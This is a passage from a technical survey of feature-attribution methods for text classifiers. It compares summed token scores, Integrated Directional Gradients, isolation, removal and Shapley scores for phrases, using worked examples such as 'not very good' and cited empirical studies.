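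Scores can also be combined across texts. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, applied Integrated Gradients to models that detect dementia from speech transcripts, and averaged each token's scores over all its occurrences. They report both the mean of the signed scores and the mean of their absolute values, which can differ greatly. For example, "not" scores −2.3 in "not very good" and +1 in the earlier "not bad" example (its own −0.5 plus half of the +3 interaction). The signed mean is −0.65, which makes "not" look only mildly negative, while the absolute mean of 1.65 shows how much it matters in each text.

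### The L2 norm against the signed mean

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) measured how much the rule changes the results in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the L2 norm over a token's embedding dimensions with the signed mean. Every token has the same number of dimensions, so the mean ranks tokens exactly as the sum does, and the comparison is between keeping the sign and discarding it.

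In their main test, they gave multilingual models the same sentence pair in English and in Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French, matched up the corresponding words, and checked whether the attributions ranked them alike. For Integrated Gradients, the average rank correlation was 0.61 with the L2 norm and 0.19 with the mean. For a simpler method, the gradient multiplied by the input, the figures were 0.72 and 0.06. With Integrated Gradients, the L2 norm also matched words highlighted by human annotators better than the mean did, with a precision score of 0.63 against 0.47.

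Zaman and Belinkov conclude that the L2 norm usually gives more faithful and more plausible explanations, but their tests partly favour it. Highlights show which words are relevant but not whether they support the label, so a method that ranks words by signed score loses points for correctly putting a strong opposing word at the bottom. Agreement between translations is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a score can be stable across languages without reflecting the classifier's decision. Word length, for example, would probably correlate between translations too.

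When Zaman and Belinkov erased high-scoring words and measured the change in the prediction, the L2 norm's advantage almost disappeared. For Integrated Gradients, erasing the top words lowered the predicted probability by 0.310 with the L2 norm and 0.304 with the mean. They attribute such small differences to noise, because sentences with missing words are unlike the training data. The two rules may instead be about equally good at finding words that affect the output. In either case, the L2 norm can't show whether a phrase counted for or against the label, which is what matters most for "not very good".

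### Integrated directional gradients

*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) presents IDG, a method that scores combinations of features as well as individual features. IDG starts with a family M of groups taken from the sentence's parse tree. M includes every embedding dimension, token, word and phrase in the tree, and the whole sentence.

For a group S, let z_S be the vector that contains the difference x_i − b_i for each dimension in S and zero for every other dimension. IDG moves the whole text from the baseline to its final form, as Integrated Gradients does, but measures the slope of the output in the direction of z_S:

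$$\mathrm{IDG}(S)=\int_0^1\nabla f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\cdot\frac{z_S}{\lVert z_S\rVert}\,d\alpha$$

The double bars mean the vector's length. Two more steps turn this into an importance score. The dividend d(S) is the size of IDG(S) as a share of the total for all groups in M. The value V(S), which is not the subset score v(S), adds up the dividends of S and of every group in M that lies inside it:

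$$d(S)=\frac{|\mathrm{IDG}(S)|}{\sum_{T\in M}|\mathrm{IDG}(T)|},\qquad V(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;T\in M}d(T)$$

The whole text therefore always has a value of 1. The method takes little compute because it uses the same set of gradients along the line for every group in the tree, instead of running the model on all 2ⁿ masked texts.

Writing out the product in the definition reveals how IDG relates to the plain sum:

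$$\mathrm{IDG}(S)=\frac{1}{\lVert z_S\rVert}\sum_{i\in S}(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{\lVert z_S\rVert}$$

IDG(S) is the group's summed integrated gradients divided by the length of its difference vector. That length is positive, so IDG always has the same sign as the plain sum. Sikdar and colleagues use this sign to colour a phrase as supporting or opposing the predicted label, so the plain sum would give each phrase the same colour as IDG does.

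For the running example, suppose that each word has a single dimension that moves from 0 to 1.

| Group | Summed integrated gradients | Length | IDG | Dividend | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | −2.3 | 1 | −2.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| very | +0.2 | 1 | +0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| good | +0.7 | 1 | +0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| very good | +0.9 | √2 | +0.64 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| not very good | −1.4 | √3 | −0.81 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

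Sikdar and colleagues describe a group's dividend as the importance of its interaction and credit the idea to Harsanyi dividends, but the dividend is different from the interaction I(T). For example, if a model adds two inputs, f = x₁ + x₂, and both move from 0 to 1, their interaction is zero. Yet IDG is 1 for each input and 2/√2 = 1.41 for the pair, which gives the pair a dividend of 0.41. A large dividend is therefore no evidence that the model did more than add the words' separate effects.

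### The eight axioms

Sikdar and colleagues justify the method with eight axioms, properties they think any group score should have. The first four adapt standard conditions on games, and the other four adapt properties associated with Integrated Gradients.

| Axiom | What it requires of the value V |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Non-negativity | No group has a value below zero. |
| 2. Normality | The empty group has a value of zero. |
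| 3. Monotonicity | A group is worth at least as much as any group inside it. |
| 4. Superadditivity | Two groups without shared members are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. |
| 5. Sensitivity (a) | If changing a feature always changes the output, that feature and every group containing it have a positive value. |
| 6. Sensitivity (b) | If a feature never affects the output, it has a value of zero and adds nothing to any group. |
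| 7. Symmetry preservation | Two features add equal value if the model and the grouping treat them alike and they have the same inputs and baselines. |
| 8. Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function give every group the same value. |

They state that IDG satisfies all eight axioms, but a small example contradicts axiom 6. Let f = x₁, so that x₂ has no effect, and let both inputs again move from 0 to 1. IDG is 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1/√2 = 0.71 for the pair. The value of x₁ alone is 1/1.71 = 0.59 and the value of the pair is 1, so adding x₂ raises the value by 0.41 even though it has no effect on f.

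According to the published proof, removing an irrelevant feature leaves IDG unchanged. But the proof doesn't account for the length in the denominator, which shrinks when the feature is removed. Even if IDG stayed the same, the larger group's value would include its own dividend as well as the smaller group's, so the two values would still differ.

Non-negativity and superadditivity matter most for text. Negation breaks both axioms in the classifier's own subset scores, since "not" scores −0.5, and "not good" scores −1.5 although its words' separate scores add up to +1.5. IDG satisfies the two axioms by taking absolute values, so the colour, not the value, shows the direction of an effect.

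This gives an odd result when words cancel each other out. Suppose a review reads "charming but slow", with integrated gradients of +2 for "charming", 0 for "but" and −2 for "slow". These sum to 0, so the model's output is the same as at the baseline. Yet "charming" and "slow" each have a value of 0.5, and the phrase has a value of 1. Superadditivity guarantees that a phrase's value is at least the sum of its words' values, even when the words have opposite effects. V measures how much the model responded to the phrase's features, not how far the phrase moved the decision. That can be useful, because a plain score of 0 would hide two strong opposing influences.

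Sikdar and colleagues give several reasons for these axioms. They regard importance as having no direction. They compare features to players who can always do nothing and contribute zero, so no rational player would contribute a negative amount. They also suggest thinking of a feature's value as the information the model takes from it, since information is never negative. They argue that games without such conditions are hard to interpret.

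The comparison between words and players is weak because words don't choose whether to take part. The argument from information is better, but it supports only some of the axioms. Learning a second fact never reduces the information one has, which fits non-negativity and monotonicity. But in the earlier example of "boring" and "disappointing", either adjective is enough to determine the label, so the two together provide less information than the sum of what each provides alone, contrary to superadditivity.

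### "Frenetic but not really funny"

The main worked example in the paper is the sentence "Frenetic but not really funny." from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which XLNet-base classified as negative. The tokenizer splits "Frenetic" into "Fre", "net" and "ic", with values of 0.112, 0.080 and 0.076. The values of the other words are 0.137 for "but", 0.165 for "not", 0.099 for "really" and 0.189 for "funny", and the full stop has 0.138. The larger units have these values:

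| Unit | Value | Sum of its immediate parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frenetic | 0.269 | 0.268 |
| Frenetic but | 0.407 | 0.406 |
| really funny | 0.289 | 0.288 |
| not really funny | 0.454 | 0.454 |
| Frenetic but not really funny | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| the sentence with its full stop | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Each unit's value is within 0.001 of the sum of its parts' values, a difference that rounding alone could explain. The method is meant to capture how words combine, but the phrase values it produced are just sums of the values of their parts.

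The cause is the number of dimensions. If gᵢ is the average derivative of dimension i along the line, the individual dimensions contribute Σ|gᵢ| to the value, while a group's own term is at most √(Σgᵢ²). If the derivatives of k dimensions were all the same size, the group's term would be at most 1/√k of the individual total. "Not really funny" has three tokens and therefore 2,304 dimensions, so the limit would be 1/48. The phrase dividends in the invented table above are visible only because each word there has one dimension.

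The example also shows how splitting a word into pieces affects its rank. "Frenetic" has the highest value of any word when its three pieces are summed, but each piece scores lower than "funny", "not", "but" and the full stop. Taking the maximum of the pieces instead would move "Frenetic" from first to fifth among the six items, and taking the mean would move it to last.

Another example in the paper shows that the part of a text with the higher value can point in the opposite direction from the predicted label. The review begins with faint praise for a man called Ganesh, then complains that nothing about his career deserves two hours of attention. The opening clause has a value of 0.176 and the rest 0.824. According to Sikdar and colleagues, the classifier recognised the first part as positive and the second as negative. Yet it labelled the review positive, with a probability of 0.56. They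 suggest that the model's low confidence may explain the error, but say this needs further investigation.

### The case against quantitative tests

Sikdar and colleagues trained classifiers on film and Yelp reviews and searched for sentences containing negation, but present the results as individual examples and do not measure accuracy. They argue that when an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie in the data, the model or the explanation method, and an outside observer can't tell which. They raise the same problem for experiments that ask people to judge explanations. They add that tests that delete important words run the model on inputs unlike any it has seen.

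The last point is serious and also applies to every masked text in the running example, but it doesn't clearly favour IDG. Sikdar and colleagues list IDG as the only method in their comparison that avoids such inputs. But IDG computes its gradients at points between the baseline and the text, and those mixtures of embeddings generally don't correspond to any real words.

Their arguments also don't rule out tests in which the right answer is known in advance. Janizek and colleagues used simulated data with known interactions, and the two small functions above can be tested without data. We know exactly what f = x₁ + x₂ and f = x₁ do, so an unexpected score can only come from the method. Axioms are a reasonable way to compare methods when ground truth is missing, but someone still has to check that the formula satisfies them.

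### Agreement between methods on tokens and on phrases

Combining scores might still be worthwhile if larger units gave more dependable results. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) investigated this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, using six attribution methods and DistilBERT on the same kind of inference task that Zaman and Belinkov used. They split each text into short, non-overlapping phrases, called spans, and counted a span as chosen if it contained at least one of a method's top tokens. This is similar to taking the maximum score, since one high-scoring token is enough.

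On a scale where 0.5 is complete disagreement and 1 is complete agreement, pairs of methods averaged 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on spans. One cause of the difference was that methods consistently picked different words in the same phrase, so they agreed on the phrase but not on the token. In phrases such as "the ships", the plain gradient nearly always picked the noun. In about half of those cases, the gradient multiplied by the input picked "the".

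Larger units are also easier to match by chance. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, which would make part of the rise in agreement from 0.61 to 0.69 a real improvement. But their estimate assumed four chosen tokens per text, while the procedure that produced the agreement scores let the number vary and often chose more. Using that procedure, they also compared each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores. Averaged over the six methods, this baseline is about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. It rises by as much as the agreement itself, so most or all of the apparent gain could come from the larger units. Integrated Gradients did not beat its shuffled copy at either level. A stricter rule for choosing tokens brought every method above its baseline.

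Kamp and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to combine scores as IDG does, because methods favour different types of word. The objection is weaker for sums than for comparisons within a phrase. If one method gives 0.9 to "the" and 0 to "ships", and another does the reverse, both sums for "the ships" are 0.9. A sum can't correct for credit given to tokens outside the phrase, which may be common. About a tenth of the top tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients were punctuation marks, and in the "Frenetic" sentence the full stop has a higher value than "really".

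### Evidence from speech

In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) compared two approaches, combining fine-grained scores and scoring whole words, in speech rather than text. They trained copies of the same speech model with nine different random seeds. The copies made almost identical predictions, so a reliable method should give high scores to the same parts of a recording in each. The study measured reliability as the overlap between the top 20% of scores in each pair of copies.

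The raw recordings have 16,000 values per second, and Shen and colleagues averaged the scores of the individual values within each word. For intent classification, in which the model identifies what the speaker wants done, this never raised the overlap above 0.6. Perturbing each word's whole stretch of sound gave much higher overlap for this task, but it did not consistently help with identifying the speaker or the speaker's gender, probably because the relevant cues are spread across the recording.

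The comparison used averages within words, so it does not test sums directly. Only the two methods that alter the input could score whole words. Text models also start from far larger units than sound samples. Still, Shen and colleagues' explanation could apply to embeddings too. Thousands of closely related inputs each have a tiny, noisy effect, while altering a whole word can change the output enough to measure.

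## Scoring a group directly

We can hide or keep all the words of a phrase together and measure how the output changes, instead of adding up word scores. Researchers do this in three ways.

### Isolation, removal and one-player scores

The isolation score, v(S), is the output when we mask everything except the phrase. The removal score, v(N) − v(N∖S), is the change in output when we mask only the phrase. Removal is also called occlusion or, for single words, leave-one-out.

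The one-player score is a Shapley value for the phrase as a unit, so its words always enter and leave the text together. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) writes the merged phrase as [S]. *Fine-Grained Semantically Aligned Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2022) and *shapiq* (2024) call the game with merged players a reduced game. If m words lie outside the phrase, the score is

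$$\phi([S])=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|)!}{(m+1)!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup S)-v(T)\bigr]$$

Here T is the set of outside words already present when the phrase enters, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before the phrase. For "very good" in the running example, "not" is the only outside word, so the phrase enters first or second, and each case has weight one half.

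| Score | Question | Calculation for "very good" | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | How far does the phrase move the output by itself? | v(very good) | +3 |
| Removal | How does the full text's output change if the phrase goes? | −1.4 − (−0.5) | −0.9 |
| One-player | How far does the phrase move the output on average, as the other words come and go? | ½ × 3 + ½ × (−0.9) | +1.05 |
| Summed Shapley | How far do its words move the output on average, each entering separately? | 0.2 + 0.7 | +0.9 |

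These numbers are all correct. The classifier scores "very good" as strongly positive when the phrase stands alone. In the full text, "not" negates the phrase, so masking "very good" leaves only "not" and raises the score from −1.4 to −0.5.

The difference comes entirely from interactions. Isolation includes only the effects inside the phrase, which are +2 for "good" and +1 for its interaction with "very". Removal also includes the phrase's interactions with words outside it, which are −3 for "not" with "good" and −0.9 for all three words. These lower the score from +3 to −0.9. The one-player score includes half of these outside interactions, giving 3 − 1.95 = 1.05. It exceeds the summed score by 0.15 because the merged phrase receives half of the three-word interaction, while "very" and "good" scored separately receive two thirds of it.

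When there is only one word outside the phrase, the one-player score is the average of the isolation and removal scores. For a two-word phrase in a twenty-word sentence, isolation and removal each get 1/19 of the weight, and the rest comes from texts with some of the outside words masked. Computing the one-player score exactly would also require running the model on more than 500,000 masked texts, while isolation and removal require two runs each.

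The best scoring method depends on what the score is for. Scoring a phrase in isolation is useful for checking whether a classifier has learned that "very good" is praise. Removal is useful to an editor who wants to know how cutting the phrase would change this text's score. The one-player score is suited to a display that divides the whole output among phrases, because it satisfies completeness.

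*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) reports all three quantities for parts of a prompt that asks a language model to choose between two flights. For one model, removing a single price or travel time changed the answer by several times that item's Shapley value. The Shapley value was smaller because it also averages over versions of the prompt with few other words, where a price alone means little.

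Whole sentences can show the same gap. When Mohammadi added a sentence saying only that the respondent was a consumer, the probability that the model Gemma 4 12B would choose the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to about one half, a removal score of roughly −2.4 in log-odds. Yet the sentence received only about 1% of the prompt's Shapley credit. Removing a phrase can therefore change the model's output even when the phrase has a small Shapley value.

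Jin and colleagues compared isolation and removal by correlating their scores with the human phrase ratings in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Isolation did better on both BERT (0.49 against 0.41) and an LSTM, an older type of network (0.56 against 0.49), partly because the human raters also saw each phrase alone. Even with that advantage, isolation did worse on BERT than GradSHAP, a method that produces additive word scores and reached 0.60, so scoring a phrase directly does not necessarily bring its score closer to a human reading.

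### Removal scores and redundancy

The removal scores of individual words don't add up to the removal score of their phrase. Masking "very" in the full text changes the output from −1.4 to −1.5, so "very" scores +0.1. Masking "good" changes it to −0.5, so "good" scores −0.9. These scores sum to −0.8, but masking both together gives a score of −0.9.

Removing the words one at a time explains the missing 0.1. After "good" is removed, removing "very" has no effect, because "not very" and "not" both score −0.5. "Very" contributes +0.1 only when "good" is present. The gap is much larger for the whole text. "Not" has a removal score of −4.4, so the three words' scores sum to −5.2, although the output is only −1.4.

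Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, prove with a two-feature example that removal scores need not sum to the output. If the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, removing either one lowers it by 1, so the scores sum to 2, twice the output.

Redundant words cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, "boring" and "disappointing" each produce an output of −2 alone, and together they also produce −2. Masking either word leaves the other, so the output stays at −2 and each word has a removal score of 0. Masking both returns the output to 0, so the pair has a removal score of −2. Someone who saw only the word scores would conclude that neither adjective mattered, though together they decide the label.

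Words can also look redundant simply because the output is a probability. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, by Julien Delaunay, removing one of two warning signs from a medical note lowers the log-odds of "immediate care" from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. For "boring" and "disappointing", the removal scores are zero even in log-odds, so changing the scale wouldn't help, and their effect only shows when both words are masked together.

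### What replaces the missing words

Recent papers differ widely in what they substitute for a hidden word. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses padding tokens, which normally fill unused space at the end of a short text. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace, and *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the token that marks the end of a sequence. For their isolation scores on BERT, Jin and colleagues blocked attention to the words outside the phrase instead of replacing them.

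Deleting a group of words often leaves a readable text, but it can also join the words on either side into a new phrase. Deleting "boring but" from "not boring but good" produces "not good", so the removal score would include the effect of negating "good", which the original text doesn't do. Replacing the group with mask or padding tokens keeps the remaining words in their original positions and makes this less likely, but the model then has to process symbols that don't appear in ordinary text.

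Another option is to fill the gap with real words and average the output over many fillings. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish two versions. Marginal replacement draws the missing parts from the data regardless of what remains, which in text would often produce nonsense. Conditional replacement draws fillings that fit the remaining words, which is more realistic but harder to estimate correctly.

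Sampling also changes the meaning of the score. Suppose a language model replaces "very good" in "not very good" with "good" half the time and "funny" the other half, and that "not good" scores −1.5 and "not funny" −1.7. The average is −1.6, so the removal score of "very good" becomes −1.4 + 1.6 = +0.2, compared with −0.9 when we used masks. The sign changes because masking compares the text with a bare "not", while sampling compares it with other things a reviewer might have written after "not", and "not very good" is slightly milder than those. Jin and colleagues instead sample the words around the phrase, to average out the effect of its context.

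For totals over many words, the choice of replacement may matter less than how the words are grouped. Mohammadi measured how much of the Shapley credit in the flight prompts went to prices and travel times. For the model Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share was 19.1%. It stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when the output scale was changed or the placeholder was replaced with an empty string or random tokens. Merging words into larger players raised the share, partly because the credit of words merged with a price was then counted as the price's. Even when the share is stable, the scores of individual phrases can change greatly or switch sign.

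### The objection to masked text

A more basic objection is that masked texts are unlike anything the model saw in training, so its outputs on them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary prose. Lin and colleagues make this precise by comparing two models, f and f′, that give nearly the same output on every realistic input. For any set of kept words S, their outputs after replacement satisfy

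$$|f(x_S)-f'(x_S)|\le \varepsilon Q+2B(1-Q)$$

where ε is the largest difference between the models on realistic inputs, Q is the probability that the filled-in text is realistic, and B is a limit on the size of either model's output. If every filled-in text is realistic, Q is 1 and the models can differ by no more than ε. If none is, the limit is 2B, which any two models would satisfy. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every real review and still receive completely different attributions.

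Earlier work cited by Lin and colleagues shows that people can exploit this gap by altering a model so that Shapley-based explanations no longer reveal its reliance on a sensitive feature. In theory, conditional replacement closes the gap because it produces only realistic inputs, but this assumes perfect samples.

Researchers disagree about whether a mask token avoids the problem. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that a mask cancels a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. Delaunay objects that masks don't appear in the pretraining of models that predict the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about padding and all-zero embeddings. Its model is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens, so it is already trained to treat a mask as missing information.

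Even then, a mask may not be neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) tested LLaDA, another diffusion model, by appending extra mask tokens to its input. Performance fell by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the version trained to follow instructions. Appending full stops instead lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. In a second diffusion model, Dream, masks and full stops had similar effects. Appending masks isn't the same as replacing words with them, but the result suggests that a token can do harm even when it is familiar to the model.

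The objection is strongest for isolation scores in long texts. Isolating a two-word phrase in a twenty-word sentence masks eighteen words, while removing it masks only two. BERT's pretraining included masks, but mostly in sentences where the other words remained. This could help explain why Jin and colleagues found isolation promising on LSTMs but poor on deeper networks. However, they hid the other words by blocking attention rather than by replacing them with masks.

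### An audit of word removal

Delaunay tested several of these choices on "decision models" built on Qwen3.5, which return a probability for each label in a single step without writing any text. The audit compares single-word removal with three methods that mask many combinations of words. LIME fits a weighted sum of word scores to the model's outputs on randomly masked texts, giving more weight to texts close to the original. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from probabilities, and S1-SHAP does the same calculation on log-odds.

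The main measure is comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted label's probability falls when the highest-scoring words are removed, averaged over removals of 1% to 50% of the text. It is effectively a removal score for a group of words. The first three columns of numbers below come from the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, on a three-way inference task. The last column comes from a separate test of four models and gives the share of three redundant trigger words that each method ranked in its top three.

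| Method | Words deleted | Words masked | Subwords deleted | Redundant triggers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-word removal | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.590 | 64% |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.668 | 57% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.662 | 100% |
| S1-SHAP | 0.664 | 0.598 | 0.666 | 100% |
| Random ranking | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.226 | 41% |

For the trigger test, Delaunay told the models to classify a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained any of three code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When all three were present, deleting one left the probability close to 1, so single-word removal often missed them. When the rule instead required two code words together, deleting either one meant the rule no longer applied, and single-word removal found both every time. The trigger results come from 28 evaluations, some of which use the same note with a different model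 or question format.

Replacing words with a mask token instead of deleting them lowered comprehensiveness for every method but raised it for a random ranking, from 0.195 to 0.297. S1-SHAP's lead over random fell from 0.47 to 0.30. Masking random words evidently disturbed the model more than deleting them, which supports the objection to masks for this type of model but doesn't establish that deletion is neutral.

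Scoring subwords instead of words made almost no difference to comprehensiveness under deletion, which changed by at most 0.02 for any of the four methods across the audit's two datasets and two question formats. Whole words can therefore be used with little effect on this measure, but the audit doesn't test whether the scores of a word's pieces add up to the word's score.

KernelSHAP and S1-SHAP were statistically indistinguishable when Delaunay measured comprehensiveness in probabilities. S1-SHAP did better in log-odds, as expected, because it explains log-odds.

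Single-word removal was sometimes the weakest method, but on invented medical notes about 55% of its top-ranked words came from the sentences that determined the correct answer, compared with about 50% for LIME and 48% for the two Shapley methods. It also matched human highlights best. Delaunay attributes this to the notes having only one or two warning signs, so that deleting a key term has an immediate effect, whereas Shapley methods spread credit over all the words present. Removal takes little compute and is often accurate when the evidence appears once, but it becomes unreliable when the evidence is repeated.

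### Outputs that vary between runs

All the formulas so far assume that the same masked text always produces the same output. This is true if the model returns exact label probabilities, as the decision models did in Delaunay's repeated calls. If an analyst can see only the text that a language model writes, the same masked text can produce different outputs, because these models usually choose each token partly at random.

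Naudot and colleagues examined which properties of the Shapley value still hold under this randomness. Completeness fails if we rerun the model to calculate each word's value. The output on a given masked text counts positively towards the values of the words that text contains and negatively towards the values of the words it lacks, and these contributions cancel only if the output is the same in every calculation. Suppose the model scores "not good" at −1.5 when we calculate the values of "not" and "good", but at −1.3 when we calculate the value of "very". The value of "very" then falls from +0.2 to +0.13, and the three values sum to −1.47 instead of −1.4.

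Two other properties still hold, but only for measured effects. Words with equal measured effects in every combination get equal scores, and a word with no measured effect gets a score of zero. When outputs are random, however, even an irrelevant word will rarely have a measured effect of exactly zero.

Storing the first output for each masked text and reusing it restores completeness and, for ten features, reduces the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look more consistent than it is. The stored output is only one draw, and a second analysis could give different scores that also satisfy completeness. Averaging several draws reduces the noise but doesn't restore completeness if each calculation takes a new average. Storing and reusing the averages would do both, but would require more runs.

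They also describe a compromise between removal and Shapley values. A window slides along the text, and the method computes Shapley values for the features inside it while keeping everything outside in place. A window of one feature gives removal scores, and a window covering the whole text gives ordinary Shapley values. With ten features and a window of three, the method needs at most 64 runs. However, the resulting scores generally don't satisfy completeness, and features with identical roles can get different scores.

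In a small test, Naudot and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, to suggest a disease from four to ten symptoms. They measured how much its answer changed as they removed symptoms and compared each method with Shapley values calculated from fresh runs. Scores from stored outputs stayed closest to the Shapley values across different numbers of symptoms, removal scores fluctuated most, and the sliding window was in between. The test covered one model and one task and measured the similarity between written answers, so its results may not apply to a classifier's label probabilities.

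## Why a phrase's Shapley value differs from the sum of its words' values

In the running example, the one-player score of "very good" (+1.05) exceeds its summed score (+0.9) because merging the two words into one player changes their combined share of the three-word interaction. Writing both scores in terms of the interactions I(T) gives a general rule for when they differ and shows how the difference can become large enough to change the sign of a phrase's score.

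### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

Suppose we add words to a masked text in random order. The −3 interaction between "not" and "good" has no effect until both words are present, so the word that enters later receives all of it. Each word enters later in half of the orders and therefore receives −1.5 on average. In a larger set T, every word is equally likely to be the last to enter, so each receives I(T) divided by the number of words in T. A word's Shapley value is the total of these shares:

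$$\phi(i)=\sum_{T\subseteq N,\;i\in T}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

For "good" this gives 2 − 3/2 + 1/2 − 0.9/3 = 0.7, the same value as averaging over the six orders.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, derives the equal split from axioms instead. Take a model whose output is 1 if all the words in T are present and 0 otherwise. Words outside T never change the output, so they must score zero. The words in T are interchangeable, so they must have equal scores, and completeness requires those scores to sum to 1, which gives each word 1/|T|. Any model's masked outputs are a weighted sum of the outputs of such models, with the interactions as the weights. Another axiom requires scores to add when models are added, so in every model each interaction is split equally among its words.

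Zheng and colleagues prove that OR interactions are also split equally among their words. An OR interaction takes effect when the first of its words enters, and every word is equally likely to be first. "Boring" and "disappointing" therefore score −1 each, whether we describe them using AND or OR interactions.

The split is equal regardless of what each word does. "Not" and "good" each receive −1.5, even though a reader would say that "not" reverses "good".

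### What merging does to the shares

When we merge the words of a phrase S, they always enter together. Consider an interaction T that includes k words from the phrase and m words from outside it. The merged phrase and the m outside words make m + 1 units, and the phrase is the last of them to enter in 1/(m + 1) of the orders. That fraction is its share of the interaction. When the k words entered separately, they received k/(k + m) between them. The one-player score is therefore

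$$\phi([S])=\sum_{T\cap S\neq\emptyset}\frac{I(T)}{1+|T\setminus S|}$$

This table applies both rules to "very good" and omits interactions that equal zero.

| Words in T | I(T) | Share when separate | Amount | Share when merged | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | +2 | 1 | +2 | 1 | +2 |
| very, good | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| not, good | −3 | 1/2 | −1.5 | 1/2 | −1.5 |
| not, very, good | −0.9 | 2/3 | −0.6 | 1/2 | −0.45 |
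| Total | | | +0.9 | | +1.05 |

Only the three-word interaction is divided differently. In general, subtracting the summed score from the one-player score gives

$$\phi([S])-\sum_{i\in S}\phi(i)=-\sum_{T\cap S\neq\emptyset}\frac{m\,(k-1)}{(m+1)(m+k)}\,I(T)$$

where k and m depend on T. The fraction is zero if m = 0, because the phrase then receives the whole interaction either way. It is also zero if k = 1, because merging doesn't change the number of units in the interaction. An attribution conflict therefore requires an interaction that includes at least two words from the phrase and at least one word outside it. For the three-word interaction, k is 2 and m is 1, so the fraction is 1/6 and the difference is 0.9/6 = 0.15.

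The conflict therefore arises because "not" cancels most of the emphasis that "very" adds, and negation alone wouldn't cause it. The −3 interaction between "not" and "good" is the largest in the example, but it contributes nothing to the difference. Without the three-word interaction, "very good" would score +1.5 by both methods, although "not" would still reverse the label.

In a three-word text, the difference between a pair's Shapley value and the sum of its words' values is the same for every pair. In "not very good", it is 0.15 for "not very", "very good", and "not" with "good", because only the interaction among all three words affects it, and each pair contains two of those words. We therefore can't use the size of the difference to tell which two words belong together.

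The fraction is never negative, so merging never increases a phrase's share of an interaction. The words outside the phrase receive whatever it loses, which is why "not" goes from −2.3 to −2.45. A two-word phrase can lose at most 17% of any interaction, but a five-word phrase can lose up to 38%. If interactions are equally strong, we should expect larger conflicts for clauses than for short phrases.

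Parts of this derivation are well established. The merged share dates from at least 2007, when *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values* (Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto) derived it for cooperative games in general. *Union Shapley Value* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) gives the shares for both merged and summed scores.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) compares the importance of a group of features with the sum of its members' importance. It finds that interactions between two features in different groups cancel out, and suggests using the remaining difference to measure more complex interactions between groups. For a phrase, this difference can be zero even when the phrase has complex interactions with the rest of the text, because it misses interactions that include one word from the phrase and several from outside, and because interactions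 with opposite signs can cancel.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two scores agree if the groups of features are statistically independent and the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Independence matters with conditional replacement, because the filled-in values can depend on features in other groups, but it isn't needed with a fixed mask token. The condition on the model is also stricter than necessary, since it rules out all interactions between groups, including those that cause no conflict, such as the −3 between "not" and "good".

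### When the sign changes

Suppose that in the text "no thumbs up", no word has any effect alone, "thumbs" and "up" have an interaction of +3.5, and all three words together have an interaction of −6. Every other interaction is zero, so the full text scores −2.5.

| | Thumbs up | No | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate words | 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| "Thumbs up" merged | 3.5 − 3 = +0.5 | −3 | −2.5 |

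When scored separately, "thumbs" and "up" together receive two thirds of the −6, which makes their total negative. The merged phrase receives only half, so its value stays positive. A display that colours words would mark both "thumbs" and "up" as counting against the label "positive", while one that colours phrases would mark "thumbs up" as counting for it. Both displays would show exact Shapley values that satisfy completeness, so more computation wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

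If these are the only two interactions, the phrase's score and the sum of its words' scores have opposite signs whenever the interactions do and the three-word interaction is between 1.5 and 2 times as large as the pair's. Real phrases involve more interactions, but the sign can change only if the two scores differ by more than the magnitude of the summed score. Phrases with scores close to zero are therefore most at risk of a sign change.

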